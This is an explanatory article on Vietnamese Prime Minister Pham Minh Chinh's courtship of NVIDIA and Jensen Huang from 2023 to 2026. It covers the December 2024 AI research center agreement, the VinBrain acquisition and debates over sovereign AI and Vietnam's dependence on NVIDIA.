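# Pham Minh Chinh's dealings with NVIDIA and Jensen Huang on AI infrastructure in Vietnam

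## How did Chinh's relationship with NVIDIA begin?

Pham Minh Chinh was prime minister of Vietnam from April 2021 until 7 April 2026, when the National Assembly elected Le Minh Hung to succeed him (Ha Le, *Mr. Le Minh Hung unanimously elected as new Prime Minister of Vietnam*, 2026). The prime minister runs the government and its ministries but ranks below the general secretary of the Communist Party. Chinh began courting the American chip company NVIDIA and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in September 2023. In December 2024, the two men watched their representatives sign an agreement in Hanoi on an AI research and development center and an AI data center.

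Huang co-founded NVIDIA in California in 1993 and was its chief executive when he dealt with Chinh. The company started with graphics cards for computers. The main chip on a graphics card, the graphics processing unit (GPU), does thousands of simple calculations at the same time. This makes it useful for drawing images and also for training large AI models, which consists mostly of multiplying huge tables of numbers and can be divided among many small processors. By December 2023 NVIDIA had a market value of nearly $1.2 trillion and about 80% of the world market for GPUs, according to the Vietnamese trade newspaper Công Thương.

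An AI data center is a building of networked servers, usually filled with GPUs, that supplies computing power for AI. Companies in a country without one can rent capacity abroad, but this leaves them dependent on foreign suppliers and may mean sending sensitive data out of the country. Truong Quoc Hung, who headed the Vietnamese company VinBrain, said in Hanoi in December 2023 that success in AI depends on data, computing power and people. He thought Vietnam's population of over 100 million gave it the data, and that it could train the people at home. *Nvidia's pledge boosts hopes for Vietnam's AI industry* (Luu, 2023) reports that the computing power behind most of VinBrain's results came from NVIDIA products.

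### The September 2023 partnership and the visit to headquarters

On 10 September 2023 President Joe Biden and Nguyen Phu Trong, then the party's general secretary, raised US–Vietnam relations to a "comprehensive strategic partnership", Vietnam's highest level of diplomatic ties. Chips were a large part of the new relationship. The two governments signed a memorandum on semiconductor supply chains, and Washington offered $2 million to start training labs for chip assembly, testing and packaging, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) on the visit. The Americans wanted more chip capacity in countries they considered reliable. On 11 September Biden met Chinh in Hanoi and the two announced the semiconductor partnership, according to the White House.

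The fact sheet's one sentence on NVIDIA says it was working with three Vietnamese companies on AI for cloud computing, cars and healthcare. They were the information technology firm FPT, the military-owned telecommunications group Viettel and the conglomerate Vingroup.

Chinh then flew to the United States for the UN General Assembly and spent the afternoon of 18 September in Silicon Valley. He visited NVIDIA first, before Meta and the chip-design software company Synopsys. Huang showed him the company's products. Chinh asked NVIDIA to keep investing in fields that matched Vietnam's priorities, talked about training and technology, and invited Huang to Vietnam. He also hoped that NVIDIA would open a production facility there, according to Việt Nam News' *PM Chính visits Silicon Valley, calls for stronger investment* (2023). He told the leaders of six ministries to work out the details with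 the company, according to Viettel AI's *The Prime Minister visits NVIDIA* (2023), a repost of the government's account.

NVIDIA already had some business in Vietnam. Viettel had signed a memorandum with it in 2022 and described itself as the only Vietnamese member of NVIDIA's "AI Nation" partnership program, with plans for work on computer vision, language processing and robotics. The Vietnam Academy of Science and Technology, a state research body, had a project for a supercomputer using the A100, one of NVIDIA's data center GPUs. The project seems to have been at an early stage, since Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam's tech future in focus* (2023) described the academy as still "looking into" such a system that December.

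Huang's answer to Chinh is harder to establish, partly because of translation. Đỗ (2023), in *Nvidia looking to boost cooperation with Vietnam*, wrote that Huang hoped Vietnam would become NVIDIA's "production base" in Southeast Asia. Tri Duc (2023), in *Major Vietnam, US tech firms sign deals*, used "production hub", and the English text on Viettel's page used "major manufacturing hub". A Vietnamese photo caption on that page uses *cứ điểm*, which means a base or foothold, not necessarily a factory. The caption proves little by itself, but the same word appeared again in December.

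Huang later gave Chinh's visit much of the credit for what followed. "He passionately convinced me that Vietnam should be Nvidia's second home," he said at the signing in December 2024 (Luu, 2024, *Jensen Huang hails 'birthday' of Nvidia Vietnam as AI development milestone*). Chinh was present, so Huang may have been generous out of courtesy to his host.

### The Hanoi meeting of December 2023

Huang came to Hanoi on 9 December 2023 from Malaysia, where NVIDIA had a $4.3 billion deal with a unit of the conglomerate YTL to develop AI infrastructure, as Anh Minh reported in *US firm Nvidia wants to set up chip hub in Vietnam* (2023). Chinh received him the next afternoon.

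The fullest English account is World & Vietnam Report's *PM Pham Minh Chinh receives President and CEO of US chip giant* (2023). Chinh asked NVIDIA to help Vietnam build and carry out its national semiconductor strategy and develop every stage of the industry, from design to packaging and testing. He also wanted training facilities, research and design centers, large data centers and high-performance computing. He told Huang that Vietnam had about 6,000 engineers in the chip industry and aimed for 50,000 by 2030. That would be an eightfold increase in about seven years, and CSIS's *Vietnam*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, described a chronic shortage of engineers in the country. Chinh promised to form and head a working group to advance the cooperation.

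Huang replied that NVIDIA considered Vietnam its home and wanted to set up a base there. The base would attract talent from around the world, support startups and help a Vietnamese chip and AI industry grow. He praised the country's mathematicians and software skills.

*NVIDIA to turn Viet Nam into major chip manufacturing hub* (2023), an English-language article from the Vietnamese government's news portal, VGP, calls NVIDIA "the world's largest chip manufacturer" and reports that Huang wants to open a chip production center. Reuters, also working from a Vietnamese government statement, reported a base for attracting talent and mentioned no factory, in a story that Malay Mail ran as *Nvidia CEO aims to set up a base in Vietnam* (2023). The Vietnamese-language account in Công Thương supports Reuters. In it, Huang speaks of *một trung tâm, cứ điểm*, a center or base, and chip factories appear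 only in the list of Chinh's requests. Most likely, someone at the portal presented Chinh's request as Huang's plan.

State outlets differ even on what Chinh requested. Công Thương lists his three stages as design, building chip factories, and packaging and testing. VOV World (2023), the state radio's foreign service, lists design, testing and packaging, but not factories.

NVIDIA specializes in designing chips, as FPT noted in its account of the visit, and pays contract manufacturers, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. Other firms package and test the chips and build them into servers. A plant for advanced chips costs more than ten billion dollars, and TSMC or one of its rivals would have to build it, so Huang could not have promised Chinh one on his own authority. He could offer engineers, software and training, and sell GPUs.

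Huang himself sometimes talked of production. At a seminar the day after the meeting, he said he hoped to make Vietnam "a major production and innovation centre for Nvidia's AI", according to Vietnam Investment Review's *MPI meets with Nvidia vice president to discuss AI and semiconductor cooperation*. He may have meant producing AI rather than chips. A year later, he described AI to Chinh as an industry that turns electricity and data into "digital intelligence", according to the government's account, *The Vietnamese Government and NVIDIA cooperate to establish a Research and Development* (Ha, 2024).

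Most of what the public knows about the private talks comes from readouts like these, in which the host government or its media paraphrase both sides. They are good evidence of what Hanoi wanted but much weaker evidence of what NVIDIA promised.

The public seminar on 11 December was held at the National Innovation Center (NIC), the government body outside Hanoi that supports startups and technology investment. An industry source had told Reuters beforehand to expect a technology transfer deal with at least one Vietnamese company, according to VnExpress' *United States's Nvidia set to discuss chip cooperation in Vietnam next week* (2023). Nguyen's Reuters report on the seminar, *Nvidia to expand ties with Vietnam, support AI development*, mentions no such deal. Huang named Viettel, FPT, Vingroup and the internet company VNG as partners he wanted to do more with. He also planned to set up a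 legal entity in Vietnam and spoke of developing one million AI engineers, according to The Investor's *Tech giant Nvidia plans to set up entity, make Vietnam second home*. Nguyen Chi Dung, the minister of planning and investment, asked him for research centers and labs at the NIC and in the country's high-tech parks, a much more modest request than a chip factory and one that NVIDIA could grant by itself.

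### What the $250 million counted

At the December meeting, Huang also told Chinh that NVIDIA had already invested about $250 million in Vietnam. Many later reports wrongly attribute this figure to the White House. The September 2023 fact sheet lists amounts for several other companies' projects, such as $1.6 billion for a chip packaging plant by the American firm Amkor, but none for NVIDIA.

The misattribution of the $250 million investment figure to the White House probably began with a sentence in Nguyen's Reuters report of 11 December. The sentence mentions the figure, then NVIDIA's partnerships with Vietnamese companies, and ends by citing a White House document, so a reader could easily take the document as the source for both. Reuters had cited it two days earlier for the partnerships alone. On 12 December, TrendForce's *Nvidia CEO Visits Vietnam, Plans to Establish Chip R&D Base*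 (2023) explicitly credited the figure to the White House. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Sees Vietnam as Potential Second Home, Reports Say* (2023) correctly attributed it to the Vietnamese government's news website, which had reported on the meeting. Vietnam Investment Review wrote that NVIDIA was looking to establish a presence with the money, as though the company had yet to spend it.

None of these accounts breaks down the $250 million, so we don't know what it included. It probably didn't include offices or laboratories of NVIDIA's own, because in December 2023 the company was still only planning a Vietnamese legal entity, and the research center it announced a year later was its first in the country (NVIDIA, 2024). In the same release, which TechPowerUp reprinted, NVIDIA said it had been investing in Vietnam's "technology ecosystem" for eight years and mentioned more than 100 startups in its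 support program and 65 universities. Some of the $250 million may have been this kind of support, which a company can value more or less as it likes.

According to Luu, Huang said at the seminar that NVIDIA's income from Vietnamese clients was over half a billion dollars a year. The total he said the company had invested in Vietnam up to then was equal to about six months of that income at most.

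### From the Hanoi meeting to the 2024 agreement

In 2024 executives and officials took over most of the work. Keith Strier, the NVIDIA vice president for worldwide AI initiatives, met Dung in Hanoi on 22 April and then toured the NIC. His delegation also planned stops in Danang and Ho Chi Minh City. It had come to assess conditions for an AI research and training center, a supercomputer, and moving part of NVIDIA's GPU production to Vietnam, as Anh Minh reported in *US chip giant Nvidia delegation discusses AI, semiconductor cooperation with Vietnam* (2024). The center and the supercomputer look like early versions of what the government and NVIDIA agreed that December. Moving GPU production would have needed the consent of NVIDIA's contract manufacturers.

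On 23 April, during Strier's visit, FPT announced it would spend $200 million on an "AI factory", NVIDIA's name for an AI data center. FPT (2024) planned to equip it with NVIDIA software and the H100, the successor to the A100, and rent its computing power to businesses. It called the facility a "sovereign cloud", which echoes Sovereign AI, NVIDIA's term for a country's ability to develop AI with its own computing infrastructure, data and workforce. FPT's schools and university would also teach NVIDIA's programs, aiming to reach at least 30,000 students in five years.

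The $200 million came from FPT, not NVIDIA, and some of it would pay for NVIDIA products. The two companies had worked together since 2023, when FPT's cloud business became NVIDIA's first Vietnamese cloud partner. In its original release, FPT (2024) announced a "comprehensive strategic partnership" with NVIDIA, the phrase the two governments had used for their new relationship. The version on FPT's website mentions only an "initiative" in collaboration with NVIDIA. FPT built the facility, which NVIDIA has since described as running on H100 and H200 GPUs.

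The talks between the government and NVIDIA are less publicly documented. Index.vn's *Vietnam signs NVIDIA AI Research and Development Center agreement* describes four months of negotiation by the NIC, a government team and Vietnam's consulate in San Francisco, whose staff worked late into the night to match office hours in Hanoi. Huang reportedly compared this with 18 months for a similar center in Taiwan. If the account is right, serious bargaining began around August 2024. But the article is undated and wrongly calls Huang a senior vice president, so its details are somewhat doubtful.

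Chinh and Huang seem not to have met during those months. At the signing on 5 December 2024, Chinh said they had met three times in just over a year, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnamese Government, US chip giant NVIDIA sign cooperation agreement*. The visit to headquarters, the Hanoi meeting and the signing make three. They did keep in touch, and Huang told Chinh that day that Chinh's messages and the 2023 visit had convinced him of what Vietnam could do, according to Ha.

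## What did the government and NVIDIA agree in December 2024?

Nguyen Chi Dung, the minister of planning and investment, signed the agreement for Vietnam on 5 December 2024 at the government's headquarters in Hanoi. Jay Puri, NVIDIA's executive vice president of worldwide field operations, signed for the company, according to Hanoi Times' *Vietnam partners with NVIDIA to establish AI research center*. Chinh and Huang watched the signing and later toasted the deal with *bia hoi*, a cheap draft beer, at a Hanoi restaurant, according to The Diplomat's *Vietnam Signs Agreement with Nvidia to Establish AI Research and Data Centers* (2024).

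Hoang Anh Tuan, then Vietnam's consul general in San Francisco, said officials printed the final text of the agreement at 16:00, about an hour and a half before the ceremony. Index.vn carries his account of the four months of talks without saying where it first appeared. He said members of the team slept two or three hours a day and lost weight. He gave Chinh much of the credit, saying that a directive from Chinh pushed the officials along and a message from him convinced NVIDIA to proceed.

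Tuan worked for the government that Chinh led, so he had reason to flatter him, and Index.vn doesn't quote the directive or the message. Huang publicly thanked Chinh for his messages, so Chinh certainly sent some. It is less clear how much they mattered, because NVIDIA already had a profitable business in Vietnam. In October, probably while the talks were going on, it had also signed a separate agreement with the NIC on developing a nationwide AI "ecosystem", according to Hanoi Times.

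It isn't clear how binding the December document is. The government called it an agreement between itself and NVIDIA, but Vietnam Investment Review (2024) called it a memorandum of understanding between NVIDIA and Dung's ministry. Such memorandums usually record what the two sides intend to do and leave enforceable promises to later contracts.

### The research and development center

The Vietnam Research and Development Center (VRDC) is the better documented half of the deal. NVIDIA said in its press release that it would use the center to develop software. The center would also work with companies, startups, government agencies, universities and students to speed up the use of AI in Vietnam. Researchers and startups could use the center's "infrastructure" to build applications for healthcare, education, transportation and finance.

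VAN's *CEO Jensen Huang* (2024) reports that Huang said at the ceremony that the center would work on AI, software and system technologies, and that NVIDIA planned to use it to train "a large number of AI researchers in Vietnam". Nobody mentioned making chips at the center. Dung said NVIDIA also planned to pay for internships and scholarships, according to the state news agency, VNA.

NVIDIA did not explain what "infrastructure" meant. It could mean a large GPU cluster that startups use for free, or little more than software and some office space. Analysts whose note appeared in Thailand Business News couldn't tell whether the center would amount to a GPU cluster. The location was also uncertain. AFP's *Nvidia signs deal to establish AI centre in Vietnam* (2024) first placed the center in Ho Chi Minh City, but the corrected version names no city.

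The agreement was to establish a center, and NVIDIA gave no opening date, though it wrote in its release that it "is opening" the center, which makes it sound nearly ready. The release's legal notice classes the plans for the center as forward-looking statements, which may not come true. American companies routinely attach such notices, so this one is not a sign of particular doubt.

Tuan said the VRDC would be one of NVIDIA's three world-class centers for AI research and development, alongside those in Taiwan and Santa Clara, where the company has its headquarters, as Thai reported in *US tech giant Nvidia to build AI research, data centers in Vietnam* (2024).

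NVIDIA's own list of research labs, which had 21 entries in June 2026, doesn't support this. Most of the labs are named for their subject, such as robotics or graphics, so the list doesn't show how many cities they are in. Two have place names, the Seattle Robotics Lab and the Taiwan Research Lab. If Seattle counts, Vietnam would be fourth at best. An unofficial web page, *NVIDIA Research*, adds Toronto, Tel Aviv and Zurich, among others.

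No lab on NVIDIA's list has a Vietnamese name. This is weak evidence about the VRDC, because NVIDIA may not count a software development center as a research lab. Perhaps Tuan meant only centers that NVIDIA set up with a government's help. The Taipei center, which dates from 2022 according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia rumored to be opening a second R&D center in Taiwan*, would fit that description, but the Santa Clara headquarters would not.

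### Whose data center?

Many readers of that week's news would have concluded that NVIDIA was going to build a data center in Vietnam. *Nvidia to build AI research, data centres in Vietnam with govt* (Vu, 2024), a Reuters report, said the company and the government would "jointly set up" the research and data centers. According to CAND's *NVIDIA to build AI research and data centres in Vietnam*, the NIC announced that NVIDIA would develop both. A Ho Chi Minh City government website ran the story as *Nvidia to build two AI centres in Vietnam*.

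Dung, who had just signed the document, described the arrangement differently. He spoke of NVIDIA's research center and of "Viettel's AI Data Center", which would use NVIDIA technology, according to VGP's *NVIDIA to establish AI research and development center in Viet Nam* (2024). Ha makes the same distinction in the fuller government account. In this version, Viettel owns the data center and NVIDIA is a supplier.

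Dung's version is more believable. He knew what he had signed, and a Vietnamese minister had little reason to play down an American investment. His version also fits the way NVIDIA was working in Southeast Asia, with local partners such as YTL in Malaysia, the telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison in Indonesia, and FPT in Vietnam.

NVIDIA's publications also suggest this. Its press release announced only the VRDC and did not mention Viettel or a data center. *Thailand and Vietnam Embrace Sovereign AI to Drive Economic Growth*, Salian's post on NVIDIA's blog about Huang's trip, did not mention them either. Its section on Thailand is about infrastructure, and names a Thai cloud company, SIAM.AI, and the NVIDIA chip models it planned to offer. The section on Vietnam covers the research center, universities and startups. So NVIDIA was willing to publicize a customer's computing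 plans when they were definite. It probably saw the Viettel data center as a customer's project that was not yet definite enough to announce.

Huang's spoken remarks were less precise. Luu reported that he said NVIDIA would advance Vietnam's AI "by building AI infrastructure", and AFP reported him saying that the company was helping the country build its "first AI cloud". Either remark could describe NVIDIA as the infrastructure's supplier or its owner.

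It is also unclear whether the data center was to be new. The government wrote of establishing it, while The Diplomat reported that the agreement would expand one that Viettel already owned. Developing Telecoms' *Nvidia to set up R&D centre in Vietnam for AI development* cites Bloomberg as saying that the VRDC would use the data center Viettel had opened in Hanoi earlier that year.

Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Open Vietnam AI Center in Southeast Asia Push* (2024) contains no such claim. It reports Dung as saying that the research center, "along with a Viettel Group data center that uses Nvidia technology", would help develop AI in Vietnam. An earlier version of the story, which The Edge Malaysia ran, has the same sentence. The writer at Developing Telecoms most likely took "along with" to mean that the research center would run on the data center, which would be a sensible arrangement because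 a software center needs GPUs.

### What neither side published

In its first story on the signing, Reuters reported that the details were not yet public (*Nvidia signs AI cooperation agreement with Vietnamese government*). Neither side appears to have released the text since. The statements and press reports from the time also give no cost for either center, no number of GPUs, no staffing target, no deadline and no indication of who would pay for what.

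Viettel says its head, Tao Duc Thang, had proposed to Huang that the two companies jointly build, invest in and operate a GPU supercomputer, starting with 1,000 GPUs by 2025, or about 125 of the eight-GPU servers that data centers commonly use. Nothing shows that NVIDIA accepted the proposal or that the agreement included this number. In August 2026 an NVIDIA vice president was still proposing to build AI infrastructure and GPU capacity with Vietnam, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *NVIDIA proposes four strategic pillars for cooperation with Viet Nam* (2026), although he may have meant additional capacity.

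Such terms can be made public. DIGITIMES reported that NVIDIA received NT$6.7 billion (about $222 million) in subsidies under a Taiwanese government program for research centers, and that its plan there included hiring 1,000 new researchers. Taiwanese taxpayers can therefore compare the subsidies with the hiring. For the VRDC, outsiders can't tell how many engineers NVIDIA promised, and without a deadline they can't tell whether it is late.

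Vietnam's commitments are just as unclear. Chinh said his government would create "the most favorable conditions" for the cooperation, in a spirit of "harmonized benefits and shared risks", according to VGP. This could mean tax breaks, land, quick permits or a commitment to buy NVIDIA's products, or it could be a courtesy that Vietnamese leaders extend to most large foreign investors.

### The purchase of VinBrain

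During the same visit, Huang announced that NVIDIA had bought VinBrain, the Vingroup startup whose head had talked about Vietnam's prospects in AI a year earlier. VinBrain made software that helps doctors read medical scans and combine them with information such as blood tests and vital signs. *Nvidia buys Vingroup's AI subsidiary* (Anh and Luu, 2024) reports that VinBrain had supplied 182 hospitals in Vietnam, the United States, India, Australia and elsewhere. Yao had already promoted its work on NVIDIA's blog, in *Vietnam's VinBrain Deploys Healthcare AI Models to 100+ Hospitals*.

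NVIDIA did not disclose what it paid for VinBrain. Vingroup held 49.74% of the company at the end of September 2024, a stake worth over $126 million according to Vingroup's financial report, as cited in *Nvidia appoints new chairman to Vietnamese AI firm following acquisition from Vingroup* (Bao and Binh, 2025). *Nvidia acquires AI unit of Vietnamese private giant Vingroup* (Tri, 2024) describes the same sum as the amount Vingroup had invested. If the stake was worth $126 million, the whole company would have been worth about $250 million, but a figure in a shareholder's accounts can differ greatly from the price a buyer pays.

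The purchase went through at once, unlike the two centers. By the end of December an American subsidiary of NVIDIA controlled VinBrain, whose chairman was Mark Steven Hoose, NVIDIA's chief tax officer. Hoose also ran NVIDIA Vietnam Company Limited, the local legal entity that Huang had said he would set up. Bao and Binh report that NVIDIA established it in May 2024, about seven months before Huang declared 5 December "the birthday of Nvidia Vietnam".

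Huang called VinBrain "the starting point of a major future design center" but did not say what the center would design. VinBrain's staff wrote medical software, which is closer to the stated purpose of the VRDC than chip design, NVIDIA's best-known work. He may have meant that VinBrain's engineers would become the VRDC's first staff, but NVIDIA did not mention VinBrain in its release about the VRDC.

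Jeff Nijsse, who teaches software engineering at RMIT University, told Vietnam Investment Review that VinBrain also gave NVIDIA "a head start in health data", and that Vietnam should be careful about how companies collect, use and pay for its people's data. On the day he confirmed the purchase, Huang urged Vietnam to treat its data as a national resource and to process it at home. NVIDIA, an American company, now owned one of the Vietnamese firms best placed to process the country's medical data. Whether NVIDIA gained any rights to hospital records would depend on VinBrain's contracts with the hospitals.

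### The "second home" pledge

Government accounts date Huang's promise to make Vietnam NVIDIA's "second home" to his visit in December 2023, and VGP reports that he repeated the promise at the signing. According to Ha, Chinh called the agreement a milestone that showed Huang's commitment to the promise, and added that "what is said must be done".

Huang's promise to make Vietnam a second home for NVIDIA is hard to break because it doesn't specify a sum of money, a number of jobs or a date. NVIDIA left the promise out of the press release and the blog post, so the evidence for it comes from Huang's speeches and Vietnamese accounts of his meetings. By the end of 2024, NVIDIA had more in Vietnam than it had a year earlier: a legal entity, a company with engineers and customers, and a signed plan for a research center.

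Huang was also courting Vietnam's neighbors. Earlier that week in Bangkok, he had said that Thailand's data belonged to the Thai people and "should be harvested by your people", according to Salian. In Hanoi he said that Vietnam's AI should be processed, built and operated in Vietnam. A government that followed this advice would need its own AI data center, and in 2024 it would most likely have bought the GPUs from NVIDIA.

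## What did Chinh want from NVIDIA?

At the signing in December 2024, Chinh asked NVIDIA to help Vietnam create a "new production force". The phrase comes from Marxism, in which a society's productive forces are the workers, tools and knowledge it uses to make things. To Lam had become the Communist Party's general secretary that August. In September he published an article on digital transformation as a way of developing these forces, according to *Balancing Without Allying* (2026), a paper on Vietnamese strategy from Harvard's Belfer Center. Chinh was using the party's language to describe what he wanted from an American company, and he also invoked Lam in his remarks to Huang.

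Translators differ on what the new force would be based on. VOVWORLD has "the intelligence of the Vietnamese people", while Ha has "Vietnamese artificial intelligence". In Vietnamese, intelligence is *trí tuệ* and artificial intelligence is *trí tuệ nhân tạo*, so a translator could easily confuse the two. VOVWORLD's version fits better with the rest of Chinh's remarks, in which he asked for training to develop Vietnamese people's abilities and called people the center and goal of development.

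Chinh asked for AI infrastructure, support for startups, and advice on developing AI in a way that suited Vietnam's conditions, history and traditions. He also wanted AI to help exploit what Ha translates as "underground space, sea space, and outer space". The World and Vietnam Report's *PM Pham Minh Chinh witnesses signing cooperation agreement with US chip giant* adds technology transfer, cloud computing and the Internet of Things (everyday devices and machines that exchange data online) to the list. NVIDIA had no obvious role in some of this. Chinh seems to have been going through his government's priorities, some of which happened to match what the company sold.

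More practically, he asked NVIDIA to keep working closely with the NIC, Dung's ministry, leading technology companies and the best technical universities. NVIDIA was already doing some of this, though how much is unclear. According to Ha, Huang told Chinh that 36 universities were cooperating with the company, but NVIDIA's press release of the same day gives 65. Perhaps the higher figure includes universities with looser ties.

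Chinh also wanted Vietnam to have a leading role in the region. In the press release, he said he and NVIDIA would create "a bright future for the innovation ecosystem and high-tech industry in Southeast Asia". Companies often help draft such quotations, so the wording may not be entirely his. Dung was more ambitious and told the meeting that Vietnam could become a leading center of AI research in Asia.

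In return, Chinh offered his "harmonized benefits and shared risks", which *Vietnam, NVIDIA partner to establish AI hub, boost tech development* (Anh Nhi, 2024) gives as "shared risks and mutual benefits". Taken literally, this means both sides gain if a project succeeds and lose something if it fails, which is hard to apply to a supplier. When Viettel buys GPUs for a data center, NVIDIA is paid whether or not customers come, and Viettel owns chips that lose value within a few years. NVIDIA would share the risk only if it invested in the data center or took its payment from the revenue. *Vietnam urges Nvidia to deepen AI partnership* (Hai Yen, 2025) reports that in September 2025 Dung was still urging the company to act as a "strategic investor", so the government evidently wanted NVIDIA to put in money as well as sell chips.

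### From chip factories to computing power

In December 2023, Chinh asked for help with every stage of the chip industry. A year later, the requests that Ha, VOVWORLD, Anh Nhi, and The World and Vietnam Report listed covered AI, data and training instead of chip production. Vietnamese officials had spent much of 2024 talking to NVIDIA and had probably learned that it could not provide a factory. Some of the change may also be because the two sides were signing an agreement about AI.

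*Viet Nam seeks NVIDIA's support for sovereign AI development* (Thuy Dung, 2025), a September 2025 article on the government's news portal, still called NVIDIA "the world's largest chip manufacturer".

Vietnam's leaders kept pursuing chips. Lam received Huang the day after the signing and called NVIDIA a leading strategic partner in both semiconductors and AI, according to VOVWORLD's *Vietnam views NVIDIA as leading partner in semiconductor, AI*. In November 2025, Chinh asked a delegation of foreign chip executives to help Vietnam with research, design and manufacturing, not just testing and packaging, according to Pham (2025), *Prime Minister asks international businesses to help Vietnam develop comprehensive semiconductor industry*. He had asked Huang for much the same thing two years earlier. On another occasion, Chinh thanked the head of the US Semiconductor Industry Association for putting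 Vietnam in touch with its members, including NVIDIA, according to the People's Army Newspaper's *PM calls on U.S. firms to invest in semiconductor, AI, cloud computing*.

Chinh and Huang do not seem to have met again before Chinh left office in April 2026, but other people kept up the relationship. Michael Kagan, NVIDIA's chief technology officer, spoke at the NIC on 14 March 2025 and called Vietnam an attractive place for AI and semiconductor research, VietNamNet reported. It is unclear whether he met Chinh.

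### Why sovereign AI suited both sides

NVIDIA's definition of sovereign AI covers where a country's computers are and who runs them, but not who designs or makes the chips. A government can therefore buy every GPU from NVIDIA and still have sovereign AI by this definition.

This was convenient for Chinh's government. He told Huang that AI would help fulfill Vietnam's aspiration for "independence, freedom, autonomy", according to Ha, and Lam asked for help with the country's technological self-reliance. A large purchase from an American company is easier to defend at home if it counts as a step toward independence. A data center in Vietnam also lets officials decide which researchers and companies get computing time there.

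NVIDIA gained customers. A Vietnamese startup that rents computing power from a big American cloud company probably already uses NVIDIA GPUs, but the cloud company can share those GPUs among customers in many countries. If each country builds its own data center, NVIDIA can sell more GPUs.

ICTworks' *Sovereign AI is a Nvidia Sales Channel Using Development Language* makes this criticism bluntly. It traces the pitch to a February 2024 summit in Dubai, where Huang told delegates that "every country needs sovereign AI". It lists seven countries where he has repeated it, including Thailand and Japan. The article describes the buyer as "the public purse". This is only partly true of Vietnam, where FPT, a listed company, paid for its own AI factory. Viettel belongs to the military, so its spending on GPUs is closer to public money.

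Chinh does not use the term "sovereign AI" in the four accounts of his requests at the signing. The term still spread in Vietnam. Dung used it when he asked NVIDIA for help in September 2025, and Nguyễn and Nguyễn (2026) quoted NVIDIA's definition in *Xây dựng hệ sinh thái trí tuệ nhân tạo chủ quyền* ("Building a sovereign AI ecosystem"), an article in a Vietnamese science journal. One of them works for VNPT, a state telecommunications group. By June 2026, according to TechNode Global, NVIDIA listed Vietnam among the places that received its dedicated resources for developing AI, along with a dozen others including France, India and Malaysia.

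Vietnam's first comprehensive AI law took effect on 1 March 2026, five weeks before Chinh left office. Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *Vietnam Seeks Sovereign AI; Nvidia Says the Country Needs More GPUs* explains that the law makes computing capacity part of national AI infrastructure. This gave the state a reason to want more GPUs, and that August NVIDIA recommended that Vietnam draw up a national plan to expand its computing capacity.

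### Was dependence on NVIDIA worth it?

NVIDIA estimated in August 2026 that Vietnam had 10,000 to 15,000 GPUs and South Korea had 50,000 to 60,000, according to Viet Nam News' *Nvidia proposes four strategic areas of cooperation with Việt Nam* (2026). South Korea has about half as many people, so it has roughly eight to ten times as many GPUs per person. The figures come from a company that wants to sell more GPUs, but Vietnam is clearly far behind. Entrepreneur Asia Pacific reported that the South Korean government alone bought 13,000 NVIDIA GPUs in 2025, about as many as NVIDIA estimates all of Vietnam has.

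Vietnam could not have closed this gap with its own chips. James Kang, who teaches computer science at RMIT University Vietnam, said in the university's *Energy is key to Vietnam's AI sovereignty* that the country lacks the resources to build the largest general-purpose models or control the supply of advanced chips. If so, Chinh had to choose among foreign suppliers. China was the main alternative to the United States, but the Belfer Center describes Vietnamese leaders as wary of relying on Chinese technology because of the two countries' history and territorial disputes. Most of Vietnam's telecommunications networks, data centers and banks already ran on Western equipment.

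Another argument for courting NVIDIA concerns the chip supply chain. Vijayakumar, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argued that middle powers are trying to win a place in the chip industry by specializing, and praised Vietnam for its clear goals and openness to foreign partners. This supports courting chip companies in general more strongly than it supports courting NVIDIA, which offered Vietnam software work rather than a part in making chips.

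FPT Software's *FPT Champions AI Sovereignty for Vietnam's Digital Future* makes the most optimistic case. It argues that FPT's AI factory, with over 1,000 NVIDIA GPUs, protects sovereignty because sensitive data stays in the country and Vietnamese engineers can use the factory to train models in their own language. FPT has an interest in this view because it rents out the computing power, but these are real advantages over sending the data abroad.

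Critics reply that Vietnam has gained control over the wrong things. Nguyen (2026) examined the country's laws, policies and foreign partnerships in *Governing AI in Viet Nam* and found more evidence of ambition and regulatory power than of material leverage over critical chips, cloud infrastructure or models. Haakon Huynh of Columbia University used the NVIDIA partnerships as a case study and reached a similar conclusion. His abstract in NYSEAN's *Digital Sovereignty or Dependency?* describes a "negotiated dependency" in which Vietnam opens its AI infrastructure to foreign capital but keeps control over national databases and cross-border data flows.

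If NVIDIA stopped selling GPUs to Vietnam, or Washington blocked the sales, those already in the country would keep working, but Vietnam couldn't easily add to them or replace them as they aged. This would matter more as the state came to rely on AI. Under a draft national strategy, data and AI would support 60% of state agencies' policy and management decisions by 2030, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Building AI capabilities tailored to Vietnam's needs* (2026). The training that Chinh wanted could also deepen Vietnam's dependence on NVIDIA, because engineers who learn its software have a reason to keep buying the chips it runs on.

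The Belfer Center advises Vietnam not to rely too heavily on technology from a single source, or from either the United States or China. Noema's *A Third Path For AI Beyond The US-China Binary* presents Vietnam as already doing this through partnerships with NVIDIA, Japan's NTT Data and China's Huawei, an approach it calls "infrastructural nonalignment". But Kang said in RMIT Vietnam's *Vietnam's path to sovereign AI lies in specialisation, not imitation* that combining American hardware with Chinese platforms is "completely unrealistic" because of the rivalry between the two countries. Buying from a second American chip company would be simpler and would give Vietnam some protection against NVIDIA's prices, but none against US government decisions.

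In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) suggest a more modest aim for governments, which is to seek arrangements, such as open-source AI, that widen their choices without cutting them off from the best technology. NVIDIA has made Vietnam a similar offer, to help it build a Vietnamese-owned language model with tools that include NVIDIA's open-source Nemotron models. Vietnam could adapt such a model, but would still need large numbers of GPUs to train and run it.

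Chinh hoped Vietnam would take a leading role in the region, but Huang was encouraging its neighbors to build their own AI too. Orlowski, in *The Sovereignty Trap*, warns that countries pursuing sovereign AI can end up with systems they don't control, and that this could weaken cooperation in Southeast Asia. He would prefer the region's governments to coordinate. They might, for example, share computing capacity or bargain with suppliers together, though this would make it harder for Vietnam to stand out.

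### AI safety and the AI law

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Chinh raised AI safety with Huang. The "shared risks" he spoke of were apparently ordinary business risks. The accounts are short and selective, so he may have discussed AI safety without anyone reporting it, and they do not show what he thought about AI risk in general.

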